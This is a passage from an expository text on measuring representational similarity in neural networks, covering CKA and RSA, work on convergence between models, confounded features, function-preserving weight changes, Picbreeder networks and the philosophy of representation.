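Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019, compares dot products instead of distances. The first step is to centre the patterns by subtracting each unit's average activity over all the inputs. Let X and Y be the resulting tables for the two networks, with one row for each input and one column for each unit. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, give the linear version as

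CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a table. The numerator can also be written as

‖XᵀY‖² = Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of dot products. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and can't be negative. For the four items above, it is 0.98.

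RSA and CKA usually give similar answers, and Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Williams that they are mathematically equivalent if RSA centres its distances in a suitable way. Other measures differ more in which changes to a representation they ignore:

| Measure | How it compares two layers | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | Pairs units with similar responses | Reordering the units |
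| Procrustes alignment | Rotates one layer to fit the other | Rotation and reflection |
| RSA with ordinary distances | Correlates distances | Shift, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA | Compares centred dot products | Shift, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling |
| Linear predictivity | Predicts one layer from the other with any linear transformation | Any reversible linear transformation, including uneven stretching |

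Uneven stretching matters when features take up unequal shares of the variance. For example, the earlier three-unit layer has activities of ±3, ±1 and ±2 for its three features. A linear transformation converts it exactly into a layer in which all three activities are ±1, so linear predictivity gives a perfect score, while CKA gives only 0.82. The better measure depends on whether the question is about what a linear decoder can recover, which is all three features from either layer, or about the relative distances between inputs, which differ between the layers.

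### Colour networks with different inputs

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) had already used the method of the 2008 RSA paper to compare artificial networks. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had argued that nobody could determine whether two networks' activation spaces were alike. Laakso and Cottrell proposed doing so by correlating the distances between activations in one network with those in the other.

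They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with one output unit for each colour. The samples came as measurements of light at different wavelengths, which they converted into four input codes:

| Code | Input units | How it describes a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Light intensity at 12 wavelengths, scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each intensity as an eight-digit binary number |
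| Gaussian | 60 | Each intensity as a bump of activity over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The digits of the sample's position in the list |

The sequential code contains no measurement of light, but it carries some information about colour because the list was sorted with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows. Distances between inputs in this code were almost uncorrelated with those in the other codes. The distances in the real and Gaussian codes correlated with each other at nearly 1, and those in the binary code correlated with each of these at about 0.6.

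Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units but with different random starting weights. Among networks that used the same code, the distances between hidden-layer activations had correlations above 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 between networks that used the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower between these networks and the sequential ones. Training therefore made the binary networks' hidden representations more similar to those of the other networks than their input codes had been.

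In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used all 61 original wavelengths for the real code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the hidden distances of networks of different sizes that used the same code had an average correlation of 0.934, for both the real and the sequential code. The average correlation between hidden and input distances was much lower, at 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential code, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs.

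However, in this experiment the correlation between networks trained on different codes was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time, but they did not test this. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that networks of different sizes form similar representations when they receive the same inputs, and weaker evidence that they do so even when their input codes differ.

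The task also makes agreement between the networks more likely. They all had to separate the same five categories, so samples of the same colour tended to lie close together in every network. That alone produces a high correlation, even if the networks arrange the shades within each colour differently.

### Human and monkey brains

In the best-known early use of RSA, another study from 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared humans and macaques. They measured responses to the same 92 images in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The images showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The human data came from brain scans and the macaque data from recordings of single neurons, so the two sets of measurements had no channels in common.

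*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports a striking match between the two tables of distances. In both species, the patterns for animate and inanimate things were farther apart than those for smaller categories such as human faces and human bodies. In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found that distances in an artificial network trained to classify photographs also correlated with those in human inferior temporal cortex.

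Results like these led many researchers to treat image classifiers as models of the visual system. They often analysed a single trained network, and so assumed that another network trained in the same way would give much the same distances.

### Differences between training runs

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption. They trained ten copies of the image network All-CNN-C on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. Each copy classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test images correctly. The researchers then gave every network the same 1,000 images, 100 from each of the ten classes, and measured the distance between its responses to each of the 499,500 possible pairs of images. They compared these distances for every pair of networks.

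Their measure, representational consistency, is the square of the correlation between the two lists of distances. It gives the share of the variation in one network's distances that the other's distances can account for. Consistency was high in the first layer but fell with depth, dropping to 44% for All-CNN-C and 71% for a second architecture. In ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, consistency fell to 62% at its lowest, then rose to 84% in the second-last layer.

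Squaring the correlations makes these numbers look lower than Laakso and Cottrell's. A consistency of 44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.66, while their correlation of 0.934 corresponds to a consistency of 87%. The difference between the image networks is still large, comparable to what Mehrer and colleagues found when they trained networks on entirely separate sets of images from the same categories.

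Most of the inconsistency between networks came from how they represented images within the same category. When the researchers averaged the patterns for each category and compared only the ten averages, consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C rose from 44% to 88%. With ordinary distance instead of correlation distance, it rose from 74% to 95%. Because averaging smooths out differences between images, they also averaged random groups as a control. Consistency for these groups was lower, with a 95% range of 14% to 81%.

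The two-point theory of van Rossem and Saxe may explain this, because any distance that remains between two images with the same target depends on the network's state before training. Distances between images of different classes depend more on the inputs and targets, which were the same for all ten networks.

Differences between training runs matter less for studies of early layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks with a region in the middle of the visual system. AlexNet's third layer best predicts that region's activity, and consistency between training runs at that layer is above 0.95. For later layers, Mehrer and colleagues recommend basing conclusions on groups of networks instead of a single one.

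### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of the world, even if the models differ in architecture or training data. They predicted convergence across kinds of data too, so that the relations among a language model's representations of captions come to resemble those among a vision model's representations of the matching pictures. They reported that similarity between models did increase with capability.

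Some of that increase may come from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike.

The first is width. Two unrelated layers have a CKA above zero because random patterns over many units overlap by chance. If both layers have d units with independent random activities, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.5 for layers of 1,000 units. Wider models can therefore appear more similar unless the number of inputs grows with their width.

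Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so many compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were due to chance alone, the highest of 2,304 would usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one model's patterns in order, randomly reassign the other's patterns to the inputs, and recalculate the similarity. Repeating this many times gives the scores to expect when the models have no relationship. If the real score is no higher than a threshold based on the shuffled scores, they set the calibrated score to zero. They rescale higher scores so that perfect similarity still scores 1. If a study reports the score for the most similar pair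 of layers, they also take the most similar pair after each shuffle.

The four items in the earlier example can be reassigned in 24 ways, and in a third of these the two close pairs in one network still line up with the two close pairs in the other. The correlation is again 0.97 in those cases and −0.49 in the rest, so chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.97 one time in three. The corresponding CKA scores are 0.98 and 0.10, and the average over all 24 reassignments is 0.40, well above zero.

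After calibration, the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but a local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, still showed significant agreement between vision and language models. This measure lists the k closest inputs to each input in both models and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. For unrelated models, the expected fraction is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, regardless of the models' width.

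Inputs can have the same neighbours in two models but lie at different distances from them. If three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one model and at 0, 1 and 100 in another, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both. Gröger and colleagues found that distances between nearby inputs did not converge either. They therefore propose a weaker version of the hypothesis, named after Aristotle, in which models converge only in which inputs are near each other.

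*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two measures differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses the sizes of similarities, while nearest-neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identities of neighbours. Either difference could explain why one trend survives and the other does not.

Whether different networks converge on similar representations was still an open question in October 2026. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reviews four studies of convergence and notes that they use different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. In one study, the trend with model size weakened when the measure required closer agreement in length.

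The evidence is thus better for shared neighbourhoods than for a common geometry with equal relative distances. This is compatible with the differences that Mehrer and colleagues found between training runs, because models can become more alike as they grow and still differ a good deal, and the image networks agreed well on the arrangement of whole categories. Agreement on neighbours might also come from overlap in the text and images used to train large models, rather than from anything that all capable systems must discover.

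### Different features, same distances

Even a high similarity that chance can't explain may be misleading. RSA compares distances without identifying the features that produce them, so two systems can use different features and still have matching distances. Dujmović and colleagues give the example of one system that responds only to how shiny objects are and another that responds only to shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are similar in shininess and shape, and dogs differ from them in both. If tested on these objects, the two systems would appear to represent the world in the same way.

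Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect, and they first demonstrated it with points on a plane. One system measured similarity by the distance between points, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin. When the points formed two clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters were far apart and also lay in different directions, so the two systems had highly correlated tables. When the clusters were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction, the correlation between the same two systems' tables was low. The researchers call this dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

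They then produced both effects in deep networks. They trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and others on copies in which a single added pixel revealed the class. All images of ships, for example, had the pixel in the same place. The second group relied entirely on the pixel, so they classified the altered images perfectly but did little better than guessing on the originals.

For some of these networks, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On images with the pixels, these networks were about as similar to the ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other. Similarity was much lower when the distances between pixels were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or negatively correlated with them. On the original images, all the pixel networks had low similarity to the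 ordinary network.

Dujmović and colleagues also applied this method to brain data. They took 3,200 images that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each, positioned so that the distances between the patches of different categories matched the distances between those categories in the animals' inferior temporal cortex. Networks that relied on the patch matched the macaque data as well as a network trained on natural images did. The macaques had seen the images without the patch, so they could not have been using it.

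These demonstrations required pixel positions chosen to fit the target. In a last experiment, which used the 92 images from the study of humans and macaques, the researchers instead placed the pixels according to the category hierarchy alone, with animate things near one another and faces closer to faces than to bodies. The pixel networks again matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as networks trained on natural images did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it less well.

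Any feature that follows the same hierarchy could therefore produce the match. Many features probably follow it, since dogs and cats are more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to an aeroplane. Dujmović and colleagues show that a high RSA score cannot rule out a confounded feature as the cause, though they acknowledge that their experiments do not show that one caused any particular published result.

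### An easy feature can hide a hard one

RSA can also mislead when two networks share a feature. Hermann and Lampinen first reported the problem in 2020, and Lampinen and colleagues illustrate it with networks that learned an easy feature, a hard feature or both. The networks that learned both features performed both tasks, but RSA showed them as very similar to networks that learned only the easy feature and very different from those that learned only the hard one.

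The size of the effect depends on each feature's share of the variance. Suppose a layer represents two independent features, each on half the time, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The CKA between this layer and one that represents only the easy feature is 10/√101, or 0.995. The CKA between it and a layer that represents only the hard feature is 1/√101, or 0.10. A researcher looking only at these numbers might conclude that the first network had not learned the hard task.

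The hard-only networks did not look very similar even to one another. Like the two exclusive-or networks, they can compute the same feature but place the inputs at different distances from each other. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

This result is a problem for neuroscientists, who often use the similarity between individual brains as a noise ceiling, the highest score they could reasonably expect from a model. In the experiment with several tasks, the easy networks would exceed the ceiling set by the hard networks, even though they could not perform any of the hard tasks.

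Lampinen and colleagues suggest that easy features may also explain some of the convergence between models. If the simplest or most common features dominate every system's representation, the representations will appear to converge whether or not those features matter most to what the systems do. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that similar limits on efficient computation and learning lead different systems to similar solutions. Similarity scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

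### Stimuli, measures and statistical tests

The most direct remedy for confounded features is to choose inputs that separate them. To find out whether a system responds to shininess or shape, researchers can add a matt ball and a shiny box to the balloons and light bulbs. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on a wider range of datasets and running controlled experiments that vary one property at a time. They also recommend "controversial stimuli", which Golan and colleagues designed to draw different predictions from competing models. Natural photographs contain too many features to separate them all, so these tests can exclude particular confounds but not all of them.

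Another remedy is to combine several measures. Wu and colleagues used 35 vision models trained on the same ImageNet images to test how well each measure separated models with different architectures or training methods. They scored separation as the average similarity within families of models minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. RSA scored 3.95, linear CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while more flexible measures such as linear predictivity separated the families less well. A combined measure, which strengthens similarities found by several measures, separated the families more sharply than any single measure.

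This test favors measures that detect how a model was built, which may not be what a researcher wants to know. Two models from different families could use the same features in slightly different proportions. Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them give more weight to features with more variance. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in measures that depend less obviously on variance, and they doubt that changing the measure will solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance completely would give noise as much weight as the features that matter.

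Functional tests such as model stitching can add a different kind of evidence. In stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then check how well the combination performs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that the test has to run in both directions. Stitching from the first network to the second will succeed if the first's hidden layer contains everything the second needs, even if the second has discarded information that the first needs.

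Researchers use statistical inference to account for chance, small samples and differences between individual networks. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, tests whether two systems are more alike than unrelated ones. Resampling the inputs shows how much a score depends on the choice of images. Researchers should resample whole images rather than single distances, because the distances are not independent. With 92 images there are 4,186 distances, and each image contributes to 91 of them. Training several networks, as Mehrer and colleagues recommend, shows how much the score varies between training runs.

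None of these tests detects a confounded feature. Shuffling breaks the link between the two systems' responses to each image, which also removes any similarity the confound produced. The unshuffled score then exceeds the shuffled scores just as clearly as it would if both systems used the same feature.

Dujmović and colleagues consider RSA more informative when researchers compare a system with tables of distances built from explicit hypotheses than when they compare it with another complex system. One table might contain the distances expected if only the images' brightness mattered, and another the distances expected if only their shape mattered. Flesch and colleagues used RSA this way in their study of the tree pictures. The best match favours one stated explanation over the others, although a feature nobody included may fit better.

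## Networks that compute the same function with different representations

A network's input-output function does not determine its representational geometry, even in very simple networks, which makes similarity scores harder to interpret. For example, consider a linear network with two input units, two hidden units and two output units, in which both layers of weights pass their input on unchanged. Multiplying the weight into the first hidden unit by 10 and the weight into the second by 0.1 changes the geometry of the hidden layer. Multiplying the weight from the first hidden unit to the output by 0.1 and the weight from the second by 10 then restores the original function.

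| Input | Hidden pattern before | Hidden pattern after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

The output stays the same for every input. But the distance between the hidden patterns for (1, 0) and (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.1, and the distance between those for (0, 1) and (1, 1) rises from 1 to 10.

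Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. In this example, Q has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A rotation preserves the distances between hidden representations, but most choices of Q change them.

The reverse is also possible. Changing only the readout weights gives the network a different function and leaves every hidden pattern where it was.

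### The set of all perfect solutions

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the training error of a two-layer linear network. They call this set the solution manifold. Their description holds for any training data and any method of finding the weights, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

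The set also includes variations that Q does not produce. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the incoming weights for that direction can take any value. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout weights cancel it.

Braun and colleagues divide the solutions into four overlapping classes. A network with three weights can show the differences. Two input units connect to one hidden unit with weights a and b, and the hidden unit has a readout weight c. The only training example has input (1, 0) and target 1. Because the second input is 0, b has no effect on the output, which is ca, so any solution must satisfy ca = 1.

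| Class | What it minimises, besides training error | Weights in the example | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | c = 1/a, any b | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of W₂W₁ | c = 1/a, b = 0 | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activities and readout weights | a = c = 1 or −1, any b | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight-norm | All weights | a = c = 1 or −1, b = 0 | Fixed by the data |

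Size here means the sum of squares. In the last two classes, the training data determine the dot product between every pair of hidden patterns, and therefore all the distances. Two solutions of the same class can differ only by a rotation or reflection of these patterns. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. They call a representation task-agnostic if the similarities between its patterns depend on which of the possible weights the network has.

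### An elephant in the hidden layer

To show how little the task constrains hidden representations in the first two classes, Braun and colleagues used a linear network that learns the positions of items in a branching tree. Each item has a random vector as its input, and its targets indicate which branches it belongs to. They chose a solution in which the items' hidden patterns together form a picture of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly, although the clear structure in its table of similarities was unrelated to the tree.

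The hidden patterns of the two minimum-norm solutions looked like noise by comparison, but the similarities between patterns reflected the task. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the tree had more similar patterns. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflected both this hierarchy and the accidental similarities between the random inputs. The two classes of solution coincide when the inputs are one-hot.

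The canary, salmon, oak and rose from the earlier example show what the different geometries cost. All three networks below have four hidden units and produce exactly the same seven properties for each item:

| Hidden patterns | Cosine, canary and salmon | Cosine, canary and oak | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 0.37 | 0.14 | 12.8 |
| A separate unit for each item | 0 | 0 | 16 |
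| Canary placed beside oak, salmon beside rose | 0 | 0.98 | 208 |

The third network represents the canary with the pattern (1, 0.1, 0, 0) and the oak with (1, −0.1, 0, 0). The "flies" output unit needs readout weights of 0.5 and 5 from the first two hidden units to turn on for the canary and off for the oak. The second weight is large to make up for the small distance between the patterns. The outputs don't show that this network represents a bird and a tree with similar patterns.

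### Consequences for comparing networks

Braun and colleagues also moved networks randomly through the set of solutions while keeping their outputs fixed. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden patterns soon stopped working. Neuroscientists have observed a similar change in animals, called representational drift, in which the neural activity for a stimulus shifts over time while behaviour stays stable. The simulation shows that drift doesn't necessarily mean the brain's computation has changed, but it doesn't show that drift in real brains happens this way.

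Along these random paths, RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even when the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, although a minimum weight-norm network did not perfectly match a minimum representation-norm network with the same function. Linear predictivity depended more on the class of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. A task-agnostic layer often predicted a task-specific one well because it also carried information irrelevant to the task, but task-specific layers predicted task-agnostic ones poorly.

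Almudévar and Ortega seem to contradict this conclusion by arguing that similar representations must also be functionally similar, but they define both kinds of similarity differently. They count two layers as representationally similar if the layers contain the same information about the input, and as functionally similar if ideal readouts could perform the task equally well from either. By these definitions, stretching a layer with Q affects neither kind of similarity, because a readout can reverse the stretch. Braun and colleagues instead judge representational similarity by the distances between patterns, and functional similarity by the outputs that the networks actually produce.

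### What noise selects

If so many arrangements work, something else must explain why trained networks often have hidden patterns that reflect their tasks. Two linear networks with the same product W₂W₁ give the same output for every input, whether or not it was in the training set, so generalisation can't explain why training would produce one rather than the other.

Robustness to input noise also doesn't determine the hidden representation, because the noise passes through both layers and its effect on the output depends only on W₂W₁. Braun and colleagues prove that this robustness selects the least-squares solutions. These solutions don't respond unnecessarily to directions missing from the training data, but they still allow the elephant representation.

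Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. Suppose independent noise with variance σ² disturbs every weight in the first example of this section, and the input is (1, 0). In the original network, noise in the readout weights adds 2σ² to the expected squared output error, and noise in the incoming weights adds the same amount. In the stretched network, the first hidden unit has activity 10, so readout noise adds 200σ². The second hidden unit has a readout weight of 10, which amplifies the noise in its incoming weights and adds about 100σ². The total rises from 4σ² to about 300σ², ignoring the much smaller effect of the product of the two noises.

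Large hidden activities amplify noise in the readout weights, and large readout weights amplify noise in the incoming weights. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error is lowest when the sum of squared hidden activities and squared readout weights is lowest. Networks that minimize this sum form the minimum representation-norm class, and the data determine the geometry of their representations.

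Braun and colleagues suggest that this pressure could help explain why brains and artificial networks sometimes have similar representations, since connections between biological neurons are noisy. This explanation has not been demonstrated. Ordinary artificial networks have no noise in their weights unless someone adds it, but methods that favour small weights can have a similar effect.

### Nonlinear networks

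No complete description of the solutions exists for nonlinear networks in general. Rectified linear units limit the changes that Q can make, because mixing the activities of two units generally changes which inputs turn them on. However, several changes still preserve the function exactly:

| Change to the network | Why the outputs stay the same |
|---|---|
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | The unit's activity scales by the same number |
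| Add units with outgoing weights of zero | Later units receive nothing from them |
| Duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | The two halves add up to the original contribution |
| Change the incoming weights for input directions absent from the data | The data never activate them |

Braun and colleagues tested these function-preserving changes on networks with 1,024 rectified linear hidden units, trained from small initial weights to classify MNIST digits. Before the changes, the hidden activity patterns were clearly more similar within a digit class than between classes. The changes alone could produce hidden patterns whose similarities no longer reflected the task.

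In a separate demonstration, the hidden patterns for 1,024 training images were altered until together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every image. Keeping the predicted classes the same is a weaker condition than preserving the function, because the scores behind a prediction can change without changing which class comes first.

The effects of noise matched the linear theory. Input noise did extra damage only to networks whose weights had been changed for input directions absent from the data. Weight noise did extra damage to networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units. Duplicating units did the least harm of these three changes because noise in the two copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the error on test images.

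### Why the path of training matters

The theory of Braun and colleagues describes which solutions exist but does not predict which one training reaches. In a linear network, the balance between the layers helps determine this. Training in small steps preserves W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, so this difference stays close to zero if all the weights start close to zero. The difference is exactly zero for the original network in the first example. For the stretched network, its diagonal entries are −99.99 and 99.99, so gradient descent from small weights cannot reach this network, even though the network's training error is zero.

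When the difference is zero, the two layers are balanced and produce a given W₂W₁ with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Incoming weights for directions absent from the data receive no error signal, so they also stay close to zero. Successful training therefore ends near a minimum weight-norm solution. This is why the network that learned its modes from small weights ended with a geometry that one could calculate from the training data alone.

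Larger starting weights can lead to other geometries, as in the networks with unbalanced layers. The task-specific patterns in a trained network are therefore evidence of how it was trained as well as what it computes.

The argument is less complete for nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues point to research on implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions more readily than others even when the training objective doesn't explicitly reward them. But a bias toward small weights does not guarantee a representation that people would find orderly.

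### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same function in very different ways. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. A small neural network drew each picture, computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made random changes to the weights and wiring of the networks that people chose.

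Such a network has only two independent inputs, so one can display each hidden unit's activity across all pixels as an image. Together, these images show the whole internal representation directly.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and converted it to ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two networks drew pictures that looked the same, but their hidden units differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers.

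Changing certain individual weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture without any recognisable meaning. Kumar and colleagues found similar contrasts for images of a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because properties that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation. The paper hypothesises that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, including in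 large models, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and later learning.

The comparison shows that networks with the same outputs can have very different internal representations. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because the networks differed in much more than the algorithm. Picbreeder networks started small and grew, and people selected their pictures over many generations without aiming for a skull. Symmetry appeared long before the skull did, so later networks inherited it. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which NEAT itself produced bloated networks when it had to match a fixed picture. They therefore suspect that the open-ended search matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

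The targets also favoured the evolved networks. Each skull, butterfly or apple was a picture that a compact, regular network had already produced, and people had selected it partly for its regularity. The gradient-trained network was trained on one finished picture, with no information about how a skull's mouth might move. The study also set the scale of the starting weights by a standard rule and did not test how the result depends on that scale.

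Another objection is that the trained network might be orderly along directions that don't line up with single units. Kumar and colleagues rotated each layer's activity to its principal components, which revealed only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one rotates the layer, and the picture still became distorted. These checks cover rotations but not every transformation that preserves the function. Fractured patterns also appeared in networks made only of rectified linear units, so the evolved networks' unusual mix of activation functions was not the cause.

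Later experiments show that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions to the same problem. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed hidden units that closely resembled others and retrained the rest. At the right depth, which varied by picture, the remaining units showed clearer symmetry, and more weights could change without making the object unrecognisable. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on this test. A vision-language model judged recognisability, which Do and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect measure.

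Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective but kept the architecture. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to reconstruct. The first network's units then followed the butterfly's symmetry much better, while its output stayed nearly identical. When they combined the same method with weight decay in a transformer learning modular division, the transformer grokked in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone.

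Human choices may account for some of the order in Picbreeder's networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* replicated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the people. The 2026 replication produced a skull network whose output changed fairly smoothly as its weights changed, but single weights did not neatly control features such as the mouth or eyes.

### Same outputs, different futures

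Two networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to further training. How a training step on A changes the output for B depends partly on the dot product of the hidden patterns for A and B, and Q changes that dot product.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared two kinds of networks that compute y = |x|. They built one kind by hand so that a single weight controls the slope on both sides of zero, and trained the other from scratch. They repeatedly trained both kinds towards a new slope and back again, using only positive inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less of the function on negative inputs. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage over gradient-trained networks that produce the same pictures.

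The advantage applies only to changes that suit the representation. A network that ties the two sides together can't learn an asymmetrical change without breaking the tie, and even a compatible change can break it if the step is too large. Lehman and Stanley also note that the same data can support several equally orderly representations. For example, |x| matches one section of a repeating triangular wave between −1 and 1. A network that represented the function as part of that wave would extend it differently outside this range and learn different changes easily. Which representation is better therefore depends partly on what the network must do next.

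### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, representation and function can be separated even further. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it first. Each step takes encrypted values and produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the result the same step would have produced on the original data.

A toy version of homomorphic encryption can add numbers that wrap around after 9. Each number is encrypted by adding a secret random key and keeping the last digit. With keys 8 and 9, the numbers 3 and 4 become 1 and 3. Someone without the keys can add these to get 4. Subtracting both keys from 4 and wrapping around gives 7, the correct sum. If every number gets a new random key, the encrypted digits reveal nothing about the originals, and the distances between them are meaningless. Real homomorphic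 schemes also handle multiplication, so they can run any computation built from addition and multiplication.

A system could use a feature systematically even if no simple decoder could find it, so a computation need not leave a readable trace in the activity at every step. If a linear decoder fails to find a feature in a hidden layer, the network may still be using it.

The example doesn't show that training produces anything like encryption. Cryptographers design these schemes to defeat analysis, and Lampinen and colleagues note that the schemes are too slow for many practical uses. In an ordinary network, a linear readout must also recover the outputs from the last hidden layer, so the network cannot encrypt its answers there, though it might obscure earlier steps. Small starting weights, weight decay and noise in the weights all favour simpler codes in linear networks. Finding out how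 strongly they do so in large nonlinear networks requires experiments, because the existence of encrypted computation doesn't settle the question.

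## Whether learned clusters are representations, and of what

Researchers often describe hidden units by what they represent, and might say that NETtalk's hidden layer represents vowels or that one of Hinton's units represents a person's generation. A cluster tree or a decoder shows only that certain patterns of hidden activity correlate with certain properties of the input. The claim that a pattern represents a property is stronger, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what would justify it.

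### Carrying information and representing

One property carries information about another whenever its presence changes the other's probability. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, calls this correlational information and points out that it is everywhere. Suppose vowels and consonants are equally common, and a hidden unit comes on for 80% of vowels and 40% of consonants. When the unit is on, the probability of a vowel rises from 50% to 67%, so the unit carries information about vowels. Random weights can easily produce such a unit, so networks contain this kind of information before training.

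A representation can also be wrong. If the unit represents vowels, it misrepresents every consonant that turns it on, but if it only correlates with vowels, its response to those consonants is part of the correlation rather than a mistake. Philosophers disagree about what turns information into representation, but according to Shea they all accept that correlation alone is not enough.

Philosophers also separate the thing that bears a content, the vehicle, from the content itself. In a written sentence, the vehicle is the ink on the page and the content is what the sentence is about. A network offers several candidates for the vehicle:

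| Vehicle | Example | What a second network needs to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | Hinton's unit for generation | A unit that responds to the same people |
| Direction | The difference between the average patterns with a feature on and off | A direction that follows the same feature |
| Cluster | The vowels in NETtalk | A cluster with the same inputs in it |
| Relative position | One shade of blue among other colours | The same distances to the other patterns |

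### Content as position in activation space

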